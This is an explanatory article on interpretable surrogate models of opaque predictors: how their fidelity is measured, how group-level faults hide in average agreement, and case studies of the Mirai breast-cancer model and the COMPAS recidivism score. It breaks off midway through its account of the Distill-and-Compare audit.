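# Interpretable surrogates for opaque models: how faithful they are, what they hide and what they cost

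## What a surrogate is and how its fidelity is measured

A surrogate is a model simple enough for people to read that stands in for one that is not. Banks, courts and hospitals rely on predictive models that nobody can follow line by line, such as neural networks with millions of weights, ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, and formulas that a vendor keeps secret. One way to partly understand such a model is to feed it many cases, record its outputs, and fit a small model to those outputs. The opaque model is called the teacher, and the small one is the student, or surrogate. Training a student on a teacher's outputs, instead of or as well as on actual outcomes, is called distillation.

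A student can be used to describe its teacher or to replace it. In descriptive use, the teacher stays in service, and an auditor or regulator reads the student to find out how the teacher decides. In replacement use, the student goes into service instead. A student rarely copies its teacher completely, and the part it fails to copy, the fidelity gap, causes different problems in each case. Suppose a bank's credit model marks down everyone from one district and the student, otherwise a good copy, does not. An auditor who reads the student will wrongly clear the bank, which goes on marking people down. If the bank deploys the student instead, the markdown ends. The student may be better or worse than the teacher, and the relevant measure is the performance cost, which is the accuracy lost by running the student in the teacher's place. Researchers often give it in AUC, the chance that a model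 ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs, not how accurate those outputs are about the world. If the teacher is wrong about a third of all defendants, a student with perfect fidelity is wrong about the same defendants.

### The forms a student can take

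There is no agreed test of readability. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) find general agreement only that trees, rules, scores and regressions are comprehensible as long as they have few parameters. A decision tree leads through a series of questions about the case to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is an ordered list of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case determines the prediction. A sparse linear model multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If the weights are small whole numbers, a nurse or a loan officer can do the sum by hand.

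A generalised additive model is looser. It adds up one curve per input, a form that Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, trace back to the statistics of the 1980s and 1990s:

output = α + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(debt) + …

Here α is a constant and the data determine the shape of each curve. Each curve can be plotted, so a reader can see, for example, that risk falls steeply up to the age of 25 and then levels off. Some versions, such as the explainable boosting machine, add a few terms for pairs of inputs. Without these terms, the model cannot reproduce a teacher that predicts higher risk for young people only if they are men, however much data it gets.

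A student may imitate the teacher on all inputs or only on those near a single case. LIME, a widely used explanation method, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, queries the teacher on them and fits a small linear model to the answers. That model holds only near the original case. A global student covers all inputs but, as Yao and colleagues point out, can smooth away distinct regimes in the teacher's behaviour. Builders of both kinds trade fidelity against simplicity. Vidal and Ferry write the aim as minimising L(s, t) + λR(s), where L is the disagreement between student s and teacher t, R is the student's complexity, and λ is the weight given to complexity. A larger λ produces a shorter but less faithful tree.

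In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN extracted a decision tree from a trained neural network by querying the network for labels. The same year, Breiman and Shang used an ensemble of trees to generate a dataset, then fitted a single "born again" tree to it. Both methods aimed to produce a readable model. In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used the approach for model compression instead. They compressed ensembles with thousands of components into one small neural network that matched or outperformed its teacher, according to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in 2015 and gave it its usual form. Their student trains on all the teacher's probabilities rather than only its top answer, after a "temperature" setting has flattened them so that the runners-up count for more.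 Scores of 70% cat and 25% lynx for a photograph, for example, carry more information than the label "cat". Most work on distillation since then has been about compression, so much of the evidence on fidelity comes from students that are themselves unreadable.

### Measures of fidelity

Take n test cases and write t(x) and s(x) for what the teacher and the student output on case x. Where the outputs are decisions, the natural measure is label agreement, the share of cases on which the two coincide:

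agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[t(x) = s(x)]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Agreement is easy to grasp and throws a lot away. As Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, notes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both turn into the same "yes". Where the teacher gives a score, two other measures keep that information:

mean absolute difference = (1/n) Σ |t(x) − s(x)|

R² = 1 − Σ (t(x) − s(x))² / Σ (t(x) − t̄)²

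Here t̄ is the teacher's average score. The mean absolute difference is in the units of the score, so a value of 0.04 on a probability means that the student is off by four percentage points on average. R² compares the student with a baseline that always outputs the teacher's average. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the baseline. Because R² divides by the spread of the teacher's scores, errors of the same size give a lower R² in a group of people whose teacher scores are similar.

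A surrogate with a high R² can also lead its user to the wrong choice. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives a short proof for surrogates of experiments that applies directly to surrogates of models. In its example, half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the surrogate is right about all of them except one worthless candidate, to which it assigns 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but anyone who uses it to pick the best candidate will pick the worthless one.

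Each of these measures can be computed for a single group of people, using only that group's cases. The difference between two groups' figures is the group fidelity difference, which some papers call the "fidelity gap". *ReasonX* (2026) labels each leaf of a decision tree with the estimated probability that the teacher would give the same answer there, so a reader can see which branches to trust.

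Two models can produce the same outputs while relying on different inputs. A teacher may rely on postcode and the student on income, and if postcode and income are correlated in the data, agreement will be high. To check for this, researchers compare attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one output. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the usual approach, which is to list each model's most important inputs for the same case and average the overlap between the lists across cases. If three of the top five inputs match, the overlap is 60%. Another approach compares counterfactuals, the changes to a case that would flip each model's decision.

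Attributions are noisy, though, and a low overlap between those of teacher and student can come from the explanation method. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest at 250 points in US census data. Scrambling the relations between inputs in the sample used for fitting changed the top-ranked input in 20.4% of cases, while the squared disagreement with the forest barely changed (0.0066 against 0.0064). Redrawing the sample from the same pool changed the top input in 8.0% of cases. In that set-up, a teacher and student that differ on the top input in one case out of twelve differ about as much as chance would produce.

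The last check uses the same formulas to measure agreement on off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those on which the student was fitted and tested. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a neural network to California house prices in districts from the middle 80% of the income range, and then fitted a linear student to the network. Within that range the student's R² against the network was about 0.65. It fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth of districts but stayed near 0.65 in the richest tenth. So a fidelity figure means little without the set of inputs it was measured on, and it does not always fall on off-distribution inputs. Agreement is harder to measure when the teacher draws its answers at random, as language models often do, because its answers to the same input vary.

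### What an average can hide

A student with high agreement, such as 95%, can still entirely miss a fault in its teacher if the fault affects no more cases than the two disagree on. For example, if a hidden rule in the teacher affects one application in fifty, a student with 98% agreement may not reproduce it at all.

A student can misstate discrimination by more than e, its overall rate of disagreement with the teacher. Discrimination is commonly measured by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose the smaller group makes up a share p of the population and all the disagreements fall within it. The two models then disagree on a share e/p of its members. If the teacher refuses and the student approves in every one of these cases, the student's approval rate for that group is too high by e/p, while its rate for the other group matches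 the teacher's. The student therefore misstates the parity gap by e/p, which is 25 percentage points when e = 5% and p = 20%.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority. The lender's model, the teacher, approves 480 of the 800 other applicants (60%) and 70 of the 200 minority applicants (35%), a gap of 25 points. The student makes the same decisions except that it approves 50 minority applicants whom the teacher refused. It therefore approves 120 of the 200 (60%), which closes the gap. An auditor relying on the student, which agrees with the teacher on 95% of applicants, would find no disparity at a lender that approves minority applicants at little more than half the rate of everyone else.

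No other arrangement of the disagreements gives a larger error, as long as e is no larger than p. A group's approval rate can differ between the two models by no more than the share of its members on whom they disagree, so the error in the gap is at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. With e fixed, that sum is largest when all the disagreement is in the smaller group. The same reasoning applies to scores. If the mean absolute difference is m, a group's average score can be off by as much as m/p.

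This is a worst case, because disagreements that are spread evenly across groups and run in both directions largely cancel out. But overall agreement doesn't show which case applies, and real surrogates are less faithful for some groups than for others. Reporting agreement by group narrows the range of possible error. If the auditor knows that disagreement is 5% in each group, the gap can be off by at most 10 points rather than 25. To keep the error under 5 points using overall agreement alone, the student would have to match the teacher on 99% of all cases if the minority makes up 20% of them, and on 99.9% if it makes up 2%.

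Fidelity can also vary with distance from the point being explained. Burger trained a neural network on a two-dimensional toy problem, chose 50 points where it was almost exactly undecided, and fitted a simple logistic surrogate around each. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. Compared with a constant guess, the surrogate removed about 74% of the disagreement overall but only about 26% near the point. In these undecided cases a small change flips the decision, and an applicant who has just missed a loan is likely to be one of them.

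### Agreement on a sample and exact equivalence

The surest way to avoid this problem is to reduce e to zero. Most students are sample-based, meaning that their builders check agreement with the teacher only on a finite set of cases. An exact student gives the same output as the teacher on every possible input, and such students exist for ensembles of decision trees. The ensemble's split points divide the input space into boxes, and its output is constant within each box, so a large enough single tree can reproduce it exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree and tests it on small random forests, each with ten trees of at most eight leaves. The table gives the average numbers of leaves.

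| Dataset | Forest, all trees together | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree, no longer exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
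| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

The size of an exact surrogate tree varies a great deal between datasets. On the reoffending and credit data, the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest it replaces. On the breast cancer data it has 890 leaves, too many for a person to read, even though all of these forests are tiny. The time needed to find the tree grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even checking that a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Vidal and colleagues consider exact equivalence typically out of reach for neural networks.

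Much of the exact trees' size comes from covering combinations of inputs that never occur in the training data, some of them impossible, such as a pregnant man. Removing every split that had no training cases on one side cut the average tree from 567 leaves to 33, and average accuracy on new cases barely changed (0.803 against 0.804). However, a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match its forest on every input. It still has 100% agreement with the forest on the training cases, by construction. But on the breast cancer data its accuracy on new cases was 0.946 and the forest's was 0.953, so the two must disagree on some of them.

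Vidal and Ferry describe methods that demand exact equivalence only on plausible inputs, such as those that resemble the data. This compromise is sensible for an audit of ordinary applicants, but it leaves out unusual ones, and somebody still has to decide what counts as plausible.

### Why students fall short

A student can fail to match its teacher even when it is just as large. Stanton and colleagues used neural networks of identical design for both, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, with a small network and plenty of examples, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of new images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network's agreement stayed below 80% even after the team added tens of thousands of synthetic images to the distillation set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training recipes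 reached 86%.

The team then found that the student did not match the teacher even on the images it had trained on. In a simplified version of the experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Starting the student's weights more than a third of the way towards the teacher's raised agreement to nearly 100%. The student could therefore match the teacher almost exactly, but ordinary training did not find the weights to do so. This explanation applies to neural networks but not to a linear student, whose best fit can be calculated directly with a formula. Readable students are often easier to train, but they lack the capacity to match the teacher.

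Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that could be useful in audits. Two accurate models will agree on most cases because both are right, whether or not one has imitated the other. For example, a model with 95% accuracy and one with 75% must agree on at least 70% of cases. The team therefore distilled another student from an unrelated teacher, and compared its agreement with the original teacher to that of the student trained to copy that teacher. The unrelated student often agreed nearly as much, and only agreement above its level is evidence of copying.

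Two later papers examined whether students with higher fidelity also perform better. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of training data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student trained on the true labels reached 35% accuracy, and distillation added 25 points. With all the images, it added 2. Across dataset sizes, the gain was larger where distillation had raised agreement with the teacher more, though agreement never reached 100%. But Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters tended to score lower when they agreed more with the teacher. This held on all six arithmetic and mathematics tests, clearly so on two. They also found no significant relation on any test between a student's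 score and how much the wording of its written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's.

The tasks, models and amounts of data differ too much for either result to refute the other. Either way, an auditor can't rely on a student's accuracy instead of measuring its fidelity, because the student may be getting the right answers in a different way from the teacher.

A surrogate that closely matches its model can also predict real outcomes less accurately than an equally readable model fitted directly to the data. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions, as a surrogate, and another to the real costs. The surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92, which most people would call faithful. Against the real costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the directly fitted linear model and 0.67 for the surrogate.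 Eshbaugh mentions several such cases in the abstract but reports results for only this one, on a single small dataset.

If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best straight-line fit to the network and the best straight-line fit to the data would, given enough data, be the same line. A gap between them suggests that the student, the line fitted to the network, has copied the network's errors. This is useful when the student is meant to describe the network, because an auditor wants to see those errors, but it makes the student's predictions worse when it is meant to replace the network. Its owner can easily check for this before deployment by fitting a model of the same form directly to the outcomes and seeing which of the two predicts better.

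## Breast cancer risk: a simpler model built from an insight into Mirai

Mirai is a neural network that estimates, from a screening mammogram, a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. A team led from MIT trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and it outperforms the standard clinical risk models, which use factors such as age and family history. But nobody could say how it arrived at its scores. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) identified one thing that Mirai depends on and built a simpler model around it. Cynthia Rudin was one of the senior authors, and the next section covers her general case for interpretable models alongside bail and parole scores.

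Mirai works in two stages, neither of which is readable. Its input is the standard set of four X-ray images, which show each breast from above and at an angle from the side. A convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, converts each image into a coarse grid and computes a list of numbers, called features, for every patch. A transformer, another kind of neural network, then combines the features from all four images into five risk scores, one for each year.

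### The mirroring test

Donnelly and colleagues found the clue when they ran Mirai on public datasets that had images of only one breast. Mirai requires images of both, so they used a mirror image in place of the missing one, and every score came out low. They then mirrored images from complete examinations so that the two breasts again looked identical. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even for women whose mammograms showed lesions that called for follow-up.

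This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the input and observed the effect on the output. But no real woman has two identical breasts, so the mirrored images are off-distribution, and Mirai may treat them differently from ordinary ones. The test also shows only that Mirai gives low scores when the two sides are identical. It doesn't show which kind of difference matters or whether the score rises with the size of the difference. A program that calculated the difference in the number of calcium deposits between the breasts would pass the same test.

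### How AsymMirai computes a score

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional network and replaces the transformer with a short calculation. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, write out the steps for a version of their own with the same design. With the two breasts lined up, the model first subtracts the features of one from those of the other, patch by patch, and ignores the sign:

D = |Z(right) − Z(left)|

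Here Z is the grid of features. Next, the model moves a window across the grid and records the largest difference in each feature within the window. This makes the result less sensitive to small misalignments between the two images. It then converts the list of differences M at each position into a single number:

Δ(position) = ‖W · M(position)‖

W is a table of weights set in training, and the double bars stand for the length of the resulting list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The position with the highest Δ is the prediction window, and its Δ is the score for that view. The model does all this once for the pair of images taken from above and once for the pair taken from the side, and averages the two:

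risk = ½ (highest Δ from above + highest Δ from the side)

The prediction window covers a twenty-fifth of the image, roughly 5 by 6 centimetres. The software can draw it on the mammogram as a red box, with a heat map of the Δ values across the rest of the image. This heat map shows the numbers used to calculate the score, whereas many heat maps for neural networks are estimates, made afterwards, of what mattered.

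However, only the last stage is readable, because those numbers still come from Mirai's convolutional network, which is as opaque as before. A radiologist can see where the two breasts differ most by the network's measure, but not whether the network has responded to a lump, a calcium deposit or the edge of an implant.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to make the earlier stage readable too. They replaced Mirai's convolutional network with one trained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports. They also added a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the features as 16,384 units, few of them active at once. To label a unit, they switched it off and found the sentence in the woman's report whose fit with the image dropped most. This connects a risk score to a radiologist's words, but it adds more networks, and somebody has to check the labels.

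According to Ghosh and colleagues, the original AsymMirai was trained on cancer diagnoses, not on Mirai's scores. It uses Mirai's features, but its last stage was not trained to agree with Mirai, so it is a student model only in a loose sense. A left-right model trained to imitate Mirai would probably agree with it more, so AsymMirai's fidelity figures likely understate how much of Mirai's behaviour comparing the two breasts can reproduce.

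### Fidelity and cost

Donnelly and colleagues compared the simpler model's scores with Mirai's on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients from EMBED, a collection of mammograms from Emory University. They measured fidelity by the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when two scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Depending on the year of the forecast, r was between 0.68 and 0.70. Its square is therefore roughly 0.5, which means that a straight-line function of one model's score accounts for about half the variation in the other's. r is also a lenient measure, because it ignores any difference in scale between the scores.

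Some of that agreement would exist even without the left-right comparison, because both models predict the same cancers from the same features. Donnelly and colleagues give no baseline like Stanton and colleagues' unrelated student, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.7 is due to the comparison.

The performance cost is clearer. The table gives AUCs for all women and for the two largest racial groups.

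| Group | Forecast | Mirai | AsymMirai | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| All women | 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| African American women | 1 year | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| African American women | 5 years | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| White women | 1 year | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| White women | 5 years | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Donnelly and colleagues' own paired test finds a statistically significant difference between the two models at every horizon. They call the overall loss slight and note that the models' confidence intervals overlap, but the overlap means little here because both models scored the same women. At five years, Mirai is 0.21 better than guessing and AsymMirai is 0.16 better, so the 0.05 loss is about a quarter of Mirai's advantage. The five-year figures are also a better guide to risk prediction than the one-year figures, which partly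 measure detection because some of the cancers diagnosed within a year were probably already there at the time of the mammogram.

### Results by race

In this dataset, Mirai ranked African American women less accurately than White women, and the gap was wider for AsymMirai. At one year, the gap was 0.07 for Mirai and 0.11 for AsymMirai. At five years, AsymMirai lost about two-fifths of Mirai's advantage over guessing among African American women, compared with a sixth among White women.

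The extra loss appears at all five horizons, but these draw on many of the same patients, so they are not five separate confirmations. Only 104 African American and 119 White women in this comparison developed cancer, and the interval for AsymMirai's one-year AUC among African American women runs from 0.64 to 0.83. The team tested the loss within each group but not whether it differed between groups. They also report the correlation with Mirai only for everyone together, so the group fidelity difference, which a later section examines in tabular data, is unknown.

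Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the convolutional network that AsymMirai shares with Mirai. Only 3.75% of Mirai's training data came from African American patients, compared with 42% of the data in EMBED. This difference could explain why AsymMirai inherited the gap, but not why replacing Mirai's last stage widened it.

Mirai's gap may also vary from one patient population to another. In a single-centre study of 67,019 women, reported in *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026), Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.72 for Black women, 0.70 for White women and 0.69 for both Asian and Hispanic women. Over 82% of the women were White, so the figures for the other groups are less certain. A hospital still has to test either model on its own patients to know whether it works equally well for all of them.

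### Is asymmetry the key to Mirai?

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the difference between the breasts was "a key to Mirai's reasoning", but concede that Mirai does not rely on it alone. Where Mirai and the simpler model disagree, they say they can tell only that asymmetry does not fully explain Mirai's score. The two models' scores have about half their variance in common, so a good deal of what Mirai does remains unexplained.

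The heat maps could mislead an auditor. The team describes three women who received moderate or high scores from AsymMirai but did not develop cancer. In each case, the map suggested a reason for the score. One woman had implants in both breasts, but one of the four images left the implant out, which created an artificial difference. Another had been badly positioned for the X-ray, and the third had harmless calcium deposits. The team picked these examples without knowing Mirai's scores. Mirai had placed the woman with implants at the 20th percentile of risk, which is correctly low, and the other two at the 84th and 95th.

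The maps showed three errors by AsymMirai, only two of which Mirai had also made. An auditor who took AsymMirai as a description of Mirai would have reported a weakness to missing implants that Mirai did not show in this case. Even for the other two women, Mirai's high scores could have a different cause. The maps are more useful as a source of hypotheses to test on Mirai itself, as the team did with mirrored images.

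The paper's most striking result is an AUC of 0.92 for three-year forecasts in a subgroup of 183 patients. In these women, the prediction window moved by no more than 40% of its own size from one screening to the next. The team expected such women to have early abnormalities that AsymMirai kept finding. Some did, but most simply had breasts that changed little. Only five of the 549 women who met the 40% criterion developed cancer, a rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in EMBED as a whole. The 183 were those with enough follow-up, so the AUC rests on at most five women with cancer, which makes it fragile. The team also chose the 40% threshold after looking at how performance varied with it in the same data. The AUC measures only AsymMirai's performance, so it does not show what Mirai relies on.

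*Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features* (2025) offers a rival account of Mirai. It matches the 512 features that Mirai's convolutional network computes to things that radiologists see on mammograms. The researchers built two reduced models, CalcMirai from 18 features that respond to calcium deposits and MassMirai from 18 that respond to masses. They tested both on women whose mammograms had been read as clear and who had no cancer diagnosis in the following six months. CalcMirai's five-year AUC was 0.66, the same as Mirai's, while MassMirai's was 0.57. For finding cancers within a year among all screened women, CalcMirai scored 0.76 and MassMirai 0.74, both below Mirai's 0.81.

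On this evidence, a small set of calcium features is enough to match Mirai's long-term accuracy. AsymMirai, which could use every feature but only to compare the left and right breasts, had an AUC 0.05 lower than Mirai's. The two results come from different groups of women, so they are not directly comparable. CalcMirai may also score individual women differently from Mirai, even though the two models have equal AUCs.

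The two accounts can both be right, because one concerns what the features respond to (calcium deposits) and the other concerns how Mirai combines them (asymmetry). A deposit in one breast is also a difference between the breasts, and mirroring would remove the difference while leaving the deposit visible. Mirai may largely be comparing the two sides for calcium deposits, but neither study tests that combination. The later study does rule out treating asymmetry as "the key" rather than "a key" to Mirai's predictions.

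Another study by the same group also supports the calcium account. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai on 20,187 examinations from Sweden. Its AUC was 0.95 for cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules, which often show up as bright calcium deposits, and 0.87 for invasive cancers. Wang and colleagues describe Mirai as biased towards visible lesions and suggest it may overlook subtler tissue patterns.

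### Which model clinics use

Hospitals have adopted Mirai rather than AsymMirai. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Personalizing the future of breast cancer screening* lists a network of 115 hospitals in 29 countries. That figure overstates routine use, since the clinic's *Mirai FAQ* describes Mirai as not yet approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and used primarily for research. AsymMirai appears to have no published clinical deployment, but it has influenced other researchers' models.

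The best-documented use of Mirai on current patients shows that an explanation may matter little for some purposes. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes running Mirai on 4,145 women at a public hospital between December 2024 and June 2025, which flagged 525 of them as high-risk. On certain days, the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading of their mammogram and, if necessary, further imaging the same day. One hundred accepted, and six of them turned out to have cancer, compared with two of the 858 unflagged women screened on the same days. Median time to biopsy was 20 days for the women who accepted and 59 days for flagged women on ordinary days.

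Chung and colleagues used Mirai only to choose which women to move to the front of the queue. The radiologists knew that these women had been flagged, but they were not shown the scores or any heat maps, to keep the software from influencing the diagnosis. It may have influenced them anyway, since they called back 31% of the flagged women who accepted priority, against 21.5% of flagged women on ordinary days, when nobody knew about the flags. The study excluded women with implants, so it provides no evidence about the kind of error that AsymMirai's heat map revealed.

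Mirai is no longer the leading model for predicting risk. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Mirai's AUC was 0.76, the same as that of Transpara Detection, a commercial program designed to find existing cancers. Transpara Risk, from the same company, reached 0.81. When each model was set to wrongly flag one healthy woman in ten, Transpara Risk caught about half of the interval cancers and Mirai about a third.

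Transpara Risk is also the more structured of the two. It combines separate scores for suspicious lesions, breast texture and breast density, whereas Mirai's developers trained it as a single opaque model. Radiologists would recognise all three quantities, although that doesn't make it clear how each one is calculated. The result weakens any assumption that a more structured model must be less accurate, but the two models also learned from different data, and Wang and colleagues did not include AsymMirai. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (2026) also compares Mirai and Transpara Risk, along with two other models, in the UK screening programme. However, it gives all four models aliases under an agreement with the companies, so readers cannot tell which results are Mirai's.

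### Learning from a model instead of deploying it

The mirroring test suggests a third use for an opaque model, besides deploying it and auditing it. Researchers can study the model to learn about the world, then apply what they learn without it. This is known as microscope AI, because the model serves as an instrument for observation and people make the decisions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list it among the goals of research into the inner workings of neural networks. They argue that a model that outperforms every human-designed tool probably represents something people do not yet know. For example, a superhuman reader of medical images could teach doctors about disease.

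Fidelity matters less for this purpose. Researchers who misread Mirai can still learn a true fact about breast cancer, and they can test it on patients without reference to Mirai. The drawback is that they can extract only knowledge that people can put into words or simple formulas, so they lose the accuracy that depends on the rest.

AsymMirai is a partial example. It turns a finding about Mirai into a claim about women, that local differences between the breasts predict cancer, but it still needs Mirai's convolutional network to measure those differences. Mirai seems to have drawn attention back to a known marker. The AsymMirai paper cites a successful 2013 use of left-right differences in risk prediction, although Donnelly said in *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, a Radiological Society of North America news report, that people had previously used them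 only to detect cancer, not to predict it.

Later work gives the marker some independent support. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) uses a network to estimate a woman's age separately from each breast. In two datasets, one of them EMBED, the two estimates differed more in women who later developed cancer than in women who never did, though the evidence is not strong (p = 0.048 and 0.024). The breast that later developed cancer also tended to look older, but this was statistically significant only in EMBED.

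Later models can also use findings without their qualifications. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) extends AsymMirai's comparison over several screenings. If the point of greatest difference moves by less than 40% of the window's size, the model treats the region as persistently abnormal and gives it more weight. Donnelly and colleagues used the same threshold to define their subgroup, but most of the women in it were at unusually low risk. A stable location made AsymMirai's ranking more accurate in that subgroup but was not in itself a sign of disease.

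### Readable experts with an opaque remainder

AsymMirai applies one readable rule to every woman, including those for whom Mirai's score depends on something else. An alternative is to use readable models only for the cases they can handle. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this and tests it on photographs of birds and other animals, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays.

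The method starts from a trained opaque network, f₀. From the network's internal features, it first estimates a set of concepts with names, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A selector then looks at the concepts and sends each case one of two ways. Some go to an expert, g₁, a small model trained to reproduce the network's output on those cases and to state its reasoning as a logical rule, for example "white wing and hooked beak, therefore gull". The rest go to a residual network, which learns what the expert failed to reproduce:

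r₁ = f₀ − g₁

The residual network becomes the new opaque model, f₁, and the procedure repeats with a second selector and a second expert. Each selector has to send its expert at least a set share of the cases, because otherwise it could make the expert look perfect by sending it only a few easy ones. In the experiments, the procedure produced between three and six experts before stopping, which happened once the experts covered 90% of cases or the accuracy of the last residual network fell below 70%.

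Ghosh and colleagues report that the mixture performed as well as the original network, and that the residual networks were left with the harder cases. The rules also helped the team find and correct the network's reliance on the background in a set of photographs where water birds mostly appear against water.

Unlike a single surrogate, the method marks which cases have a readable explanation, which helps an auditor. With AsymMirai, an auditor has to run Mirai as well to find out where the two disagree. But the experts still depend on an opaque network to recognise the concepts, and the team accepted concepts that the network recognised with an accuracy or AUC of only 0.7. The selectors are neural networks too, so it may be unclear why a case went to one expert and not another. If a hospital used such a mixture, the patients left without an explanation would tend to be the difficult cases,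 where a doctor is most likely to want one.

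## COMPAS: what surrogates said about a secret recidivism score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. Outside researchers can't run it on altered inputs to see how the scores change, as the team that studied Mirai could with images, so they have had to work from lists of people and the scores they received.

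The scores come partly from a 137-item questionnaire, with questions on matters such as past arrests and how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of these items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) lists 26 items behind each of the two recidivism scores, one for any new offence and one for violent offences. The software combines these items with the person's age into a raw score, then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a local population.

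### ProPublica's regression

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched them to court records to find out who was arrested again within two years. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the resulting dataset helped propel research into algorithmic fairness.

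*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 of these people. It predicts whether COMPAS rated someone as medium or high risk, rather than low, from the person's race, sex, age band, number of prior offences and type of charge. The regression is effectively a surrogate, though it isn't called one. It also uses whether the person went on to reoffend, which COMPAS could not have had as an input. The reporters included this so that they could compare people with the same outcome.

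In the regression, being black adds 0.477 to the log-odds of a higher score, being under 25 adds 1.308, being over 45 subtracts 1.356 and each prior offence adds 0.269. From these figures the reporters concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. A second regression gave 77% for the violence score.

The 45% applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not go on to reoffend. Under the regression, his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. If the same man has ten prior offences, the chances are 76.2% and 83.8%, a relative difference of only 10%. The published table does not show how often the regression agreed with COMPAS.

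### Distill-and-Compare

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues developed a more formal audit for people who cannot query the model. The audit requires a dataset with the model's scores, the actual outcomes and at least some of the inputs.

The auditor first checks that the log-odds of the outcome rise in a straight line with the score. COMPAS passed this check. A Chicago Police score failed because it was almost unrelated to the outcome below 350, after which the two rose sharply together. The team rescaled that score before continuing.

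Next, the auditor trains two generalised additive models on the same people and the same inputs. One is a student that learns to reproduce the scores. The other learns to predict what people actually did, so it is not a surrogate but a benchmark. Because both models are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one from the other, input by input:

difference(age) = f_score(age) − f_outcome(age)

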